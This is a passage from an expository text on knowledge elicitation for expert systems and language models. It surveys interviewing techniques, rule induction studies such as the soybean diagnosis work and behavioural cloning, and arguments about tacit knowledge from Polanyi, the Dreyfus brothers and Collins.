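A session usually takes about two hours. Shadbolt found that people with heavy workloads sometimes merge several incidents into one and become confused when asked for a timeline. Although this makes the method harder to use, it is a good reason to begin with the timeline, since an ordinary interviewer might have accepted the merged story. The method also works less well when each person handles only part of a problem, because they may never learn whether their judgment was right.

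### How much does each technique produce?

In 1987, Robert Hoffman compared techniques by counting how many informative propositions, or statements that told him something new, each produced per minute. Thinking aloud and unstructured interviews produced fewer than one a minute. Structured interviews, constrained tasks and tough cases produced between one and two. The difference gave engineers with limited access to an expert a good reason to plan their interviews, although it doesn't show which propositions would make a program work better.

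In *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990) ran a more controlled comparison of four techniques: the structured interview, protocol analysis, card sorting and laddering. They tested each in two fields that involved classifying things, with eight experts per field. Protocol analysis was the least efficient, even though engineers commonly used it.

Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999), in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*, explain how this series of experiments worked. The subjects in the 1990 study were Stone Age flint tools and pottery, and the experts were archaeologists. Each of them used one natural technique (the interview or protocol analysis) and one contrived technique (card sorting or laddering). The researchers rewrote everything the experts said as if-then rules in plain English, counted the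 clauses, and calculated

efficiency = clauses ÷ (minutes in the session + minutes spent transcribing and coding).

The time spent transcribing and coding after a session greatly affects how much a technique yields per minute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 40-minute card sort needs 20 minutes of coding and produces 90 clauses, while a 40-minute protocol needs 200 minutes of transcribing and coding and produces 150. The sort produces 1.5 clauses a minute and the protocol about 0.6, although the protocol captured more. Shadbolt and colleagues say that protocol analysis did capture a large amount of knowledge, some of it hard to get in other ways. The finding is therefore mainly about time, and it would matter less to a team that could transcribe and code recordings quickly, or that valued the expert's time much more than the engineers'.

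The calculation also left out preparation. An engineer has to learn enough about the subject to write the cards for a sort, or to follow what an expert is doing during a protocol.

Eight experts per subject is a small sample, especially when divided between techniques. Some results also differed between flint and pottery. One study in the series found that showing experts the rules from an earlier session affected how much they produced, but a later study with 24 experts found no effect. The poor result for protocol analysis is more reliable because earlier studies with students had found the same.

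Who the expert is can matter too. In one experiment, introverts took longer to interview than extroverts but produced more rules.

Experts' opinions of the techniques don't help in choosing between them. Shadbolt reports that experts may distrust contrived tasks and feel they are doing badly at them, but that these tasks produce as much knowledge as familiar ones, and sometimes more.

### Do different techniques reach different knowledge?

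The differential access hypothesis is the idea that different techniques are better at eliciting different kinds of knowledge. If it is true, an engineer who relies on one technique will miss some of what the expert knows, however long the sessions last. A card sort might reveal which rocks the geologist considers similar, and a protocol might reveal when he uses that knowledge.

Shadbolt says there is much evidence for the hypothesis. In the experiments he worked on, contrived techniques tended to produce knowledge that complemented what natural techniques produced, which he and his colleagues consider one of the clearest results. This is fairly good evidence that an engineer with time for two sessions should use a different technique in each.

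It is weaker evidence that the techniques reach different kinds of knowledge, because an expert who did two ordinary interviews would probably also mention some new things in the second. Each participant in these experiments used one natural and one contrived technique, so the design can't show how much of the new material came from changing technique and how much from having another session. A better test would give some experts the same technique twice and compare how much their second session added with how much it added for experts who switched.

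Most of the tasks also involved identifying, classifying or diagnosing something. Card sorts and ladders are made for sorting things into types, so they might do worse with an expert who designs copiers or schedules trains. Shadbolt and colleagues acknowledge that a good test would cover a wider range of tasks and cost much more.

The experiments did show that no single session comes close to covering a subject. In one study, researchers ran elicitation sessions with 32 geology students and compared the results with a standard account of what the task required, obtained from the students' teachers. Together, the students covered the subject well, but each covered only about 30 per cent of it. They had made very few wrong identifications while thinking aloud, so they seem to have known much more than their sessions revealed. An experiment with 32 geography students gave similar results.

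Students may not omit the same things as experts, because experts' steps have had longer to become automatic. The standard, like the surgeons' list of steps, also left out anything the teachers could not put into words.

### What the counts leave out

Counting clauses gives a technique credit for every rule it produces, good or bad. The seven-condition rule for andesite would count as seven clauses, although two would have identified the rock just as well. A rule that dacite is medium-grained counts as much as a rule that it is fine-grained, so an engineer who collected both would appear to have learned twice as much as one who collected only one of them.

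Burton and colleagues found a more serious problem when they ran elicitation sessions with people who knew nothing about the subject. These people produced plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone, and an engineer new to the subject might not be able to tell their rules from an expert's.

An elicitation study should therefore include non-experts, as Nisbett's experiment included observers, and measure how much the experts add to what the non-experts say. Even then, any rules that only the experts give might be ones they had read but never used.

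Asking the expert to check the rules helps, but only to a limited extent. *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques* (Schweickert, Burton and colleagues, 1987) tested a structured interview, twenty questions and a card sort for eliciting knowledge about lighting for industrial inspection. Two knowledge engineers separately extracted rules from the same transcripts of the interview and the twenty questions, and they agreed slightly more often on the rules from the interview. The interview and the twenty questions produced about the same number of rules, and the card sort produced fewer.

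The engineers settled their disagreements by discussion and built a program. They could use a smaller share of the rules from twenty questions than from the other techniques. They then posted the rules to the expert, who marked each one right, wrong or in need of change. The share she accepted did not clearly differ between techniques.

Two competent people read the same words and found different rules in them, so some of what ends up in a knowledge base comes from the engineer. When an engineer works alone, nobody sees this because there is no second set of rules to compare.

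Having the expert check the rules is better than just counting them, because she could reject false ones. But she may accept a rule because she thinks it is right, even if she never uses it or it describes how a colleague works. None of these comparisons changed a feature of a case to see whether the expert's decision changed. They are therefore a guide to how quickly an engineer can collect usable rules, but of little use for judging which technique gives the most faithful account of how an expert works.

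### Interviewing experts to train language models

People who train language models now have a similar problem. They want models to learn from examples of experts reasoning through a task in ordinary language. Zou and Xu (2026), in *BC Protocol*, argue that experts who write these examples alone tend to leave out steps that seem obvious, as well as their doubts and changes of mind.

Their method pairs the expert with a knowledge engineer for a spoken conversation about one of the expert's decisions. The engineer should know enough to follow, but not so much that he fills the gaps himself. When the expert pauses naturally, the engineer may ask what would follow if something had been different. This resembles one of Shadbolt's probes, but the engineer aims it at an assumption the expert has not mentioned. Afterwards, they transcribe the conversation, remove the small talk and many of the questions,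 and edit the rest into passages of reasoning, keeping the hesitations and corrections.

Zou and Xu tested the method on judgments about detective and mystery fiction. They produced 20 passages from conversations with an expert, who also wrote 20 alone on the same topics. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) rated each passage from 1 to 5 on five qualities, without being told how it was produced.

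| Quality | Conversation | Writing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Natural reasoning, with hesitations and corrections | 4.80 | 1.30 |
| No missing steps | 2.91 | 2.63 |
| Unstated assumptions made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Information for its length | 3.02 | 4.07 |
| "What if" reasoning | 1.50 | 1.20 |

Zou and Xu emphasise the first row, where every passage from a conversation scored higher than every written one. But that scale gives higher scores for hesitation and self-correction, which are common in speech and which the editors deliberately kept. People usually remove them when they write. A recording of the expert talking alone might have scored just as well, so the result doesn't show that the engineer's questions helped.

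For a knowledge engineer, the rows about missing steps and unstated assumptions matter more. The conversations did no better at making assumptions explicit, and their small advantages on missing steps and "what if" reasoning could easily be chance. The written passages packed in more information. Zou and Xu suggest that the judges may have given the expert credit for an assumption whenever he used a technical term that implied it, and that engineers with more training would do better. Both are possible, but the experiment doesn't test either.

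Zou and Xu were themselves the engineer and the expert, so all 40 passages came from one pair of people who believed in the method. By the paper's statistic, the judges' scores also agreed no better than chance on four of the five scales. For natural reasoning, Zou and Xu attribute this to the scores being tightly bunched within each group. That explanation works only if they calculated agreement separately for each group, because judges who gave nearly 5 to one group and nearly 1 to the other should agree almost perfectly across all 40 passages. Nobody checked whether the passages matched how the expert had made his decisions, and the paper doesn't test whether a model learns more from them.

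In this study, people asked the questions and the language models only marked the results. But models can also conduct interviews. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic described using its model Claude to interview 1,250 professionals about how they use AI at work. That study was about habits and opinions, so it doesn't show whether a model can draw out a skill that somebody finds hard to describe.

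Interviewing by computer is older than language models. Shadbolt describes SALT, a 1980s program that used menus to interview engineers about configuring electromechanical systems and turned their answers into rules. ETS, another program from that decade, ran repertory grids. When researchers compared software versions of techniques such as laddering and sorting with the pen-and-paper versions, they could not show that the software did better.

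Those programs could only follow a fixed pattern. A language model can interpret a free-form answer and choose the next question, which might make it a much better interviewer. It could also work through a long list of probes that would tire a human interviewer, including basic questions a person might be embarrassed to ask.

A language model's disadvantage as an interviewer is that it has already read a lot about most subjects. Burton's non-experts could produce plausible rules from common sense, and a model could produce far more convincing ones from its training. If it offers these to a busy expert, he may approve them because they are correct, and the engineer will end up with a textbook account under the expert's name. As a precaution, the engineer could have the model write down its own rules before the interview, then see which rules the expert added or corrected and test those first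 on real cases.

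## Do rules learned from an expert's decisions beat rules the expert states?

Rules induced from an expert's decisions have often predicted better than the rules the expert states when asked, though it is harder to tell whether the induced rules describe how the expert works. An engineer who distrusts an expert's explanations can collect the expert's decisions and use a program or a statistical method to find rules that reproduce them. Most experts who can't explain a diagnosis can still make one, so induction seems to avoid relying on what experts can put into words.

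### META-DENDRAL

Feigenbaum's group built one of the earliest programs of this kind, META-DENDRAL, to find rules for DENDRAL. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into pieces and measures the pieces' masses. DENDRAL needed rules to interpret these measurements. Each rule described an arrangement of atoms, the bonds that would break there and how likely this was.

META-DENDRAL worked from the spectra of molecules whose structures chemists already knew. Feigenbaum describes three stages. The program first interpreted every data point as the result of some possible break in the molecule, and added up the evidence for each kind of break. It then searched for rules, starting with one so general that it amounted to "anything breaks anywhere" and adding detail step by step. It abandoned any line of search without evidence, and stopped adding detail when a rule covered too few molecules. Finally,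 it merged rules that rested on the same evidence and adjusted the others to deal with counterexamples.

In some tests, the program recreated sets of rules that the group had earlier got from its chemists. The group then tried it on a family of complex ringed molecules that chemists had not fully worked out. It found rules for each subfamily, experts judged them excellent, and a major chemistry journal published them in 1976.

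But META-DENDRAL learned from how molecules behaved rather than from chemists' decisions. Its success shows that a program can find good rules in solved cases, including rules no expert knew, but reveals little about how chemists think. The program also drew on chemists' knowledge, since its rules described molecules in terms of atoms and bonds, much as a chemist would, and users could restrict the kinds of rule it looked for.

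### The soybean study

The best-known direct comparison of stated and induced rules is a 1980 study by Michalski and Chilausky at the University of Illinois. The rules identified which of 15 diseases a soybean plant had, using facts such as the month, the weather and the look of the leaves. A program derived one set of rules from 290 cases that plant pathologists had diagnosed, and experts stated the other. The researchers tested both sets on another 340 cases.

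Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, explain how the rules worked. For the stated rules, plant pathologists described how they made each diagnosis, and the researchers translated the descriptions into a formal notation. Each rule had significant signs, which counted for 80 per cent of the score, and confirmatory signs, which counted for 20 per cent. For powdery mildew, the significant signs were that it was August or September, the leaves were abnormal, and mildew was growing on their upper surface. The confirmatory signs were low rainfall and a normal or high temperature. A plant with all the significant signs and one of the two confirmatory signs scored

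0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

Downy mildew grows on the underside of the leaf, but the same plant still scored 0.79 for it because most of the other signs matched. The program listed every disease that came within 0.2 of the top score and passed a minimum threshold, so it would put powdery mildew first and list downy mildew as an alternative.

| Result on the 340 test cases | Stated rules | Induced rules |
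|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease ranked first or listed as an alternative | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Diseases listed per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The induced rules put the correct disease first much more often. But the stated rules nearly always included it in a list of about three, so the pathologists had mostly named useful signs. Their rules ranked the diseases badly, and the ranking depended on a formula the researchers had supplied, including the split between 80 and 20 per cent. The researchers did try several ways of combining the signs and used the best one for each set of rules. Still, a pathologist who saw mildew on the upper side of a leaf might have ruled out downy mildew at once, rather than giving it a score of 0.79.

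The induced rules also had an advantage because they were fitted to 290 cases from the same collection as the test cases. PUFF's engineers got good results from stated rules by running them on about 100 cases and having the expert correct the mistakes. A fair comparison would let the pathologists test and correct their rules on the 290 soybean cases.

The rules and the data are also in doubt. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992) reproduces letters and notes by Marion Edwards, who tried to repeat the analysis with a public copy of the data. She could not reproduce the published results for the stated rules, even the simple ones. The stated rule for one root disease required below-normal rainfall, but all ten test cases of the disease had above-normal rainfall. For a leaf disease, the stated and induced rules gave opposite conditions for rainfall, and each was supported by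 a different version of the data. Edwards suspected that her copy differed from the original, so her results don't show that the study was wrong. But if somebody wrote down "below" where the pathologist had said "above", a clerical error would have been counted as a failure of expertise.

An earlier experiment in the same project found a smaller gap. Bratko and Michie's *Some comments on rule induction* reports that in 1976 an expert's rules diagnosed 83 per cent of test cases correctly, compared with over 99 per cent for induced rules. The induced rules were more accurate in both experiments, but the expert's score seems to depend a lot on how the researchers recorded and scored what the expert said.

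### Comparing stated weights with fitted ones

The pathologists may have known which signs mattered without being able to say how much each one counted. Psychologists had been studying this problem for years with a method called policy capturing. They give a judge many cases described by the same few facts, or cues, and fit a linear model to the judgments. They can then compare each cue's weight in the model with the weight the judge claims to give it.

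Suppose a loan officer scores eight applications from 0 to 100 (all the numbers are invented). Each applicant has a low or high income, low or high savings, and a short or long time in the same job.

| Income | Savings | Time in job | Officer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Short | 20 |
| Low | Low | Long | 23 |
| Low | High | Short | 30 |
| Low | High | Long | 31 |
| High | Low | Short | 67 |
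| High | Low | Long | 72 |
| High | High | Short | 77 |
| High | High | Long | 80 |

Because the table has every combination once, the weight of a cue is the difference between two averages. The four applicants with high incomes average 74 and the four with low incomes average 26, so income is worth 48 points. The same calculation gives 9 points for savings and 3 for time in the job. The fitted model is

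score = 20 + 48 × income + 9 × savings + 3 × time in job,

where each cue counts as 1 if it is high or long and 0 otherwise. It never misses the officer's score by more than one point. Income has 80 per cent of the total weight (48 out of 60), savings 15 per cent and time in the job 5 per cent.

Suppose the officer says that income is 50 per cent of the decision, savings 30 per cent and time in the job 20 per cent. Of the 60 points to share out, income would then get 30, savings 18 and time in the job 12. A program using these weights would give 50 both to an applicant who has only a high income and to one who has everything except a high income. The officer gave the first applicant 67 and the second 31.

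The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies of this kind in 1971 and found that real judges, like this officer, overestimated how much they relied on minor cues and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones. Three cues were usually enough to account for more than 80 per cent of the variation that a model could predict. Roger Shepard suggested that this may be because people remember having considered each factor at some time, but don't notice that they rarely consider more than one or two at once. In a study of 13 stockbrokers, Slovic and his colleagues found that those with longer careers tended to describe their own weights less accurately. The theory of compilation would predict this, but a sample of 13 is too small to confirm it.

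A judge's stated weights can be right even when they differ from the fitted ones. In real applications, people with high incomes tend to have high savings, so a model can't cleanly separate the effects of the two. If every applicant in the sample had similar savings, the fitted weight for savings would be close to zero, even if the officer would refuse anyone with none. Judges may also know more than they can express in percentages. In later experiments by Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty, many people could pick out their own fitted weights from a set that included other people's. Morris and colleagues found that people who had been told to watch how they chose stated their weights fairly accurately. Researchers have since used fitted weights to train language models to report how they make decisions.

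### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

In 1970, Lewis Goldberg tested whether a model of a person's judgments could be more accurate than the person. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists, some of them trainees, had used 861 patients' scores on a personality questionnaire to judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's judgments without using the patients' actual diagnoses. On average, the psychologists' judgments correlated 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and the models' predictions correlated 0.31.

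This is called bootstrapping, because a model built from the judge's own decisions does better than the judge. Goldberg attributed this to people being inconsistent. They get tired or distracted and may judge the same case differently on another day, while a model applies the same weights every time.

Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that the models probably did not beat the psychologists mainly by extracting their expertise and removing the errors. They gave the cues random weights, keeping only the direction of each one's effect, and the predictions still correlated 0.30 with the actual diagnoses. Equal weights did better than the models, at 0.34, and weights fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46. Almost any consistent way of adding up the right cues would have matched the psychologists, so beating them is poor evidence that a model has found their method.

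A close match with someone's decisions would not prove that the model works as they do. Paul Hoffman, who helped introduce the approach in 1960, warned that a model can represent a person's judgments without describing the mental process behind them. The loan officer in the example could produce the same table by adding up three weighted cues, or by sorting applicants by income first and then moving them up or down a little after glancing at the rest of the form.

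### What the expert still has to supply

Engineers often wanted rules they could read as a series of questions. Ross Quinlan's ID3, developed in the late 1970s, builds a decision tree by choosing the question that best separates the cases, then doing the same within each resulting group. It measures how mixed a group is by its entropy, which is 1 when two outcomes are equally common and 0 when every case has the same outcome.

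Suppose a bank approved four of eight applications. Asking about steady income would split them into two groups of four, each with three cases of one outcome and one of the other, which leaves an average entropy of 0.81. Asking about earlier defaults would separate three applicants, all refused, from a group of five with one refusal and four approvals. The average entropy would then be

(3/8) × 0 + (5/8) × 0.72 = 0.45.

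ID3 would therefore ask about defaults first. It would stop dividing a group once every case in it had the same outcome.

Companies soon sold programs based on ID3 as a way around the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Bloomfield objected in *Capturing expertise by rule induction* that experts still had to choose the cases and the attributes (the facts that describe each case). If they can't explain what they do, they may not be able to choose these well. A program can also base its rules on an irrelevant attribute. If every patient in a small sample has a different age, age alone separates the cases perfectly, even if it has nothing to do with the disease.

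Bloomfield tested Expert-Ease, one of the commercial programs, on ten points on a graph, each labelled by whether it lay on the line Y = X. The obvious rule is that a point is on the line if its two coordinates are equal. Expert-Ease could only compare one coordinate at a time with a fixed value, so it divided the graph into rectangles and labelled each "yes" or "no". It would have misclassified many new points.

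Bratko and Michie replied that no method can produce a rule that its vocabulary can't express. With an attribute for whether X equals Y, the program would have found the rule immediately. They also said that newer programs could detect irrelevant attributes given enough cases, and that in their own practice induction had often done far better than interviews. Michie declared that he was a director of the company that supplied Expert-Ease.

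They were right about the vocabulary, but somebody has to think of comparing X with Y, and an expert may make that comparison without being able to say so. Shapes, smells and other things people recognise immediately are even harder to turn into attributes. Induction therefore requires less from an expert than stating complete rules does, but the expert or the engineer must still know what to record.

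Learned rules can also be hard to understand. Quinlan's trees for chess endgames were accurate, but chess experts found them very hard to follow. Even short rules can look odd. One half of the soybean program's rule for purple seed stain requires normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, and doesn't mention purple. That may be enough to separate the disease from the others in the collection, but it isn't how anyone would teach a student to recognise it. Michie himself thought an expert system should be able to justify its decisions, not only match the expert's. A system can always print a learned rule as the reason for its conclusion, but an expert may not recognise that reason.

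### Learning to fly from pilots' actions

Behavioural cloning applies induction to skills people perform continuously. It records what someone does and learns to produce the same action in the same situation. In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Claude Sammut, Scott Hurst, Dana Kedzier and Donald Michie tried it with a flight simulator. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, from take-off to landing. Whenever a pilot moved a control, the simulator recorded the action and the state of the aircraft.

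The researchers divided the route into seven stages and, for each stage, used a successor to ID3 to build a decision tree for each of the four controls. They allowed for the delay between a pilot seeing something and reacting to it. The trees could fly the whole route and land the plane. They sometimes did so more smoothly than the pilot they had learned from, probably for the same reason that Goldberg's models beat the psychologists.

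This demonstrates better than the soybean study that induction can avoid having to put skill into words, because no pilot had to explain how to fly. But the researchers chose the stages and measurements themselves. They also kept each pilot's data separate because the pilots flew differently, so the trees captured personal styles as well as general skill.

The trees linked instrument readings to movements of the controls, but did not represent the pilot's goals. Later work found that such clones easily failed when conditions changed. If a gust or a small error takes the plane somewhere the pilot never flew, the recordings contain no example of how to recover, and the clone's next action may make things worse. A pilot who knows he is trying to line up with the runway can work out what to do. So a clone can match the pilot's actions throughout a normal flight without representing the goal that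 guided them.

### Ripple-down rules: asking only for the difference

Ripple-down rules combine decisions with a small amount of explanation. They came out of work on GARVAN-ES1, the thyroid program that the Garvan Institute in Sydney used from the mid-1980s. When it went into use, experts accepted about 96 per cent of its reports. Raising this to 99.7 per cent took several years and roughly doubled the knowledge base. Each correction could make the system fail on cases it had previously got right, so the maintainers added conditions to protect those cases, and the rules grew longer.

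Paul Compton, who worked on the system, noticed that the experts' explanations changed with the situation. In *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition* (1990), he and Bob Jansen argued that experts justify a conclusion rather than report how they reached it, and that the justification depends on what they are distinguishing the case from. An expert might mention one symptom to a colleague who suspected a different disease, and another to a student who thought the patient was healthy.

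A ripple-down rules system stores each rule with the case that prompted it. When the system misjudges a new case, the expert gives the correct conclusion, and the system shows how the new case differs from the stored one. The expert then picks a difference that justifies the new conclusion.

In a simplified, invented example, the system has one rule:

IF the thyroid-stimulating hormone is high,
THEN report an underactive thyroid.

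The rule came from a patient who had a low level of thyroid hormone and was not receiving treatment. The next patient also has a high level of the stimulating hormone, but her thyroid hormone is normal and she is taking thyroid tablets. The expert says that the report should suggest that her dose may be too low. The system lists the two differences, and the expert chooses the tablets. It then adds an exception to the original rule:

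EXCEPT IF the patient is taking thyroid tablets,
THEN report that the dose may be too low.

The system checks this exception only for patients who meet the condition of the first rule, so it won't flag everyone who takes the tablets as possibly on too low a dose. If it later gets another of these patients wrong, the expert can add an exception to the exception.

With this method, as with TEIRESIAS, an expert corrects a mistake in a particular case, but doesn't have to find the faulty rule or write one that holds in general. Compton's group later used it for PEIRS, a system for reporting several kinds of laboratory test at a Sydney hospital. A pathologist added more than 2,000 rules to PEIRS himself, a few minutes at a time.

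The method has drawbacks. Experts may have to add the same knowledge in several places, because a correction made under one rule doesn't apply under another. They still have to choose a difference between cases, and may choose one that sounds medically respectable instead of the one that caught their attention. The system will give the right report either way, so we can't tell from its accuracy which one they chose. The finished structure is a history of corrections rather than a model of how a pathologist thinks.

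### Can a language model find the rules?

Language models can induce rules without a fixed list of attributes, because they can read examples and write rules in ordinary language. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used conversations in which a child in the first to fifth grade makes a mistake, each paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given.

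The stated method came from interviews with four expert tutors in earlier research. It has three steps: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each step has a menu of options. For the induced method, Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking. One typical result had eight steps, including acknowledging the student's effort, explaining the concept, asking probing questions and ending with encouragement. In one of two other conditions, the model had to write its steps without seeing any conversations. In the other, it had to fit what it found in the conversations into three steps.

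GPT-4o then used each method to reply to 122 new mistakes and scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Replies based on the freely induced steps scored on average 0.25 points higher than replies based on the experts' stated steps, and 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies.

In a second experiment, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored their replies for usefulness and caring, and the researchers calculated how far these scores fell below those of the experts' replies.

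| Guidance given to the novices | Average gap behind experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Steps stated by experts | 0.43 |
| Steps the model wrote without conversations | 0.48 |
| Steps from conversations, limited to three | 0.46 |
| Steps from conversations, no limit | −0.09 |

The novices who used the freely induced steps scored about as well as the experts. But most of their advantage over the novices who used the stated steps was in how caring their replies were. The difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance, as it was in the first experiment. The first freely induced step was to acknowledge the student's effort. This is easy to do, and about 60 per cent of the replies written with those steps opened with something like "Good try".

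The result also held when a different company's model did the scoring, and largely held when two newer models repeated the first experiment. Eight people with tutoring experience rated a sample of replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, though less closely on usefulness than on caring. Steps produced by Claude 3 Haiku, an older, weaker model, did worse than those the experts stated.

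Cho and colleagues see their results as support for Polanyi's idea that people know more than they can tell. But the experts had mentioned encouragement, and their framework lists it as one option among many. The framework is also a scheme for classifying decisions, which a novice might find hard to use as instructions. The comparison may therefore reflect how somebody wrote up the interviews more than what the experts were unable to say.

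Another result makes it doubtful that the model had found hidden expertise. When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o general tips on correcting students, taken from two college websites, its replies scored about as well overall as those based on the induced steps. The induced steps did produce more useful replies, by 0.4 and 0.6 points, so they contained something more specific to mathematics. Replies based on the induced steps also scored 0.28 points higher than replies based on steps the model wrote without seeing any conversations, so the conversations made a difference too.

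But some of the eight steps can't have come from the experts' replies. The model saw only one expert reply to each mistake, yet its steps include checking afterwards that the student has understood and ending with encouragement. It probably took these from what it had learned about teaching in general. In one of the paper's examples, a student says that Mike has 10 cookies left after eating 3 of his 4. The expert praises the attempt and suggests drawing the cookies and erasing three, without explaining a concept or asking a probing question.

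The study therefore shows that a model can turn examples of expert teaching into useful advice, but it doesn't show that the advice describes how the experts decide what to say. A better test of whether it does would be to give the model's steps to someone who hadn't seen the experts' replies and ask them to predict what each expert would do next, such as suggest a drawing or ask a simpler question. Their predictions would need to be more accurate than those of someone using only the tips from the college websites.

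## Is some expertise impossible to state as rules?

Some expertise probably can't be stated as rules that a person could read and follow. It is much harder to show that it can't be written down in any form. The philosophers and sociologists who argue that experts know more than they can say mostly support the first claim, but people often quote them in support of the second.

### Polanyi: relying on what we don't attend to

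Michael Polanyi was a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he observed that we can pick out one familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how, and concluded that we can know more than we can tell. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To recognise or do something, people rely on many particulars, such as the features of a face or the movements of their fingers on a piano.
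2. While they rely on these particulars, they attend to the whole, such as whose face it is or how the music sounds.
3. People can describe only what they attend to.
4. Therefore, skilled people can't fully describe what their skill relies on.

The first two premises are plausible. A pianist who starts watching her fingers may stumble, and the geologist who recognised Shap granite named it before he mentioned most of its features. But the third premise holds only during the performance. The pianist can watch a film of her hands afterwards, or somebody else can measure their movements. So the argument explains why experts leave things out, but it doesn't show that an observer must leave them out too.

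Polanyi considered a similar objection, that police can help a witness assemble a face from pictures of features, which seems to be a way of telling what the witness knows. He replied that the witness must already be able to match the pictures to the remembered face, and can't say how. This is a fair point about teaching, because a learner always needs some skill to use a description, but it only moves the undescribed step from recognising a whole face to comparing single features.

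His bicycle example has the same weakness. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he gave a rule for keeping one's balance, which says how sharply to turn for a given lean and speed. In metres and seconds, the physics is

radius of turn = speed² ÷ (9.8 × tangent of the angle of lean).

A cyclist leaning 5 degrees at 5 metres per second should follow a circle with a radius of about 29 metres. At twice that speed, the radius is about 117 metres. Polanyi was right that nobody learns to ride from the rule behind these figures. But physicists can state the rule, and engineers have built robots that ride bicycles by calculating their corrections, so the obstacle is that people can't use the rule while riding.

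### Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus: experts don't follow rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, aimed their book *Mind over Machine* (1986) directly at expert systems. They described five stages of skill: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A novice driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has specified, while an expert driver changes gear without thinking about it. Their argument has four steps:

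1. Beginners follow rules.
2. With enough experience, people see what to do because the situation resembles earlier ones, and they stop using rules.
3. An expert who has to give rules falls back on the ones he used when he was less skilled.
4. Therefore, a program built from those rules will be competent at best.

The brothers tested the second step on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. He played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read out to him at about one a second. He still more than held his own. This is decent evidence that a strong player can choose good moves without deliberate analysis, though it comes from one player. Kaplan could still have been using rules, because the adding would interfere only with rules that needed his attention, and on Anderson's theory of compilation he could have been using rules he was no longer aware of.

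The third step fits some of what knowledge engineers saw, such as the geologist who answered "why" questions with textbook geology. It is less convincing as a claim about experts in general, because those who were prompted well often gave rules that were in no textbook.

The argument's conclusion is its weakest part. PUFF usually agreed with its expert, and outside judges rated MYCIN's treatments at least as highly as those of Stanford's specialists. A defender could reply that these narrow tasks needed little intuition. That may be true, but the claim is only worth testing if someone says beforehand which tasks need intuition, instead of deciding after seeing which programs succeed.

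A program can also beat experts without working as they do. Gaines's example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It used special hardware to search enormous numbers of moves, and Gaines thought it revealed little about how people play. So even if the Dreyfuses are right that chess masters follow no rules, an explicit program need not play worse than a master.

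### Collins: what laboratories could not learn from papers

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. None of them built a working laser from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, but some laboratories with such contact still failed.

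These results show that the written instructions were incomplete, not that the missing parts were impossible to write. For example, the electrical lead between a capacitor and an electrode had to be short. Early builders didn't know that its length mattered, so they couldn't have mentioned it, but a visitor who copied the layout of a working laser would get it right anyway. Once physicists understood the problem, they could explain it in a sentence.

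Collins later separated cases like this from more difficult ones. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge:

- **Relational:** people could state it but haven't, because they are keeping it secret, don't realise that others need it, or haven't noticed it themselves.
- **Somatic:** the limits of the human body and brain stop people from using a statement of it. Riding a bicycle is an example.
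- **Collective:** it belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part in that society. Riding a bicycle in traffic is an example, because cyclists have to know what local drivers expect of one another.

Collins thought only collective knowledge was impossible to state in principle. Much of what knowledge engineers missed was relational knowledge, which experts can state but often don't, like the "blue widgets" that one expert mentioned only by chance.

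Collins argues that collective knowledge can't be stated as rules because a society's practices keep changing, and a written rule doesn't settle how people will apply it to a new situation. This shows that any list of rules will need updating and interpretation. But XCON's rules also needed constant updating, because Digital kept changing its products, and nobody concluded that the rules for configuring a computer were impossible to state. Collins needs to show that nobody could write an adequate list even for one moment, but changing practices don't establish this.

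Language models complicate his view. They have learned a great deal about how people use words without taking part in a society in the ordinary way. But they learned it from text written by members of a society, and nobody had to state the rules of usage for them. Their success is therefore evidence that a machine can acquire some collective knowledge, not that a person could write it down as rules.

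### A network's weights are an explicit description

The disagreement depends partly on what counts as stating something. Consider a single unit of a neural network that reads lung tests, with invented numbers. It might calculate

0.9 × trapped air + 0.4 × obstruction − 0.7 × gas transfer − 0.5

and pass on the result if it is above zero, or zero otherwise. For a patient with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, this gives 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.14 − 0.5 = 0.46. It is an if-then rule, although not one a physician would offer.

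A large language model consists of many simple calculations, and its weights specify them exactly. Anyone with the weights and the program that runs them can, in principle, reproduce everything the model does, so the model's know-how does have an explicit description.

But nobody can use this description as rules. A person reading out 70 billion weights at one a second would need about 2,200 years, and most of the quantities inside the network don't have names like "trapped air". People want an account that is short enough to read and lets them predict what the model will do. The arguments above don't settle whether such an account exists, and the answer may depend on the skill.

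### Building a model instead of extracting rules

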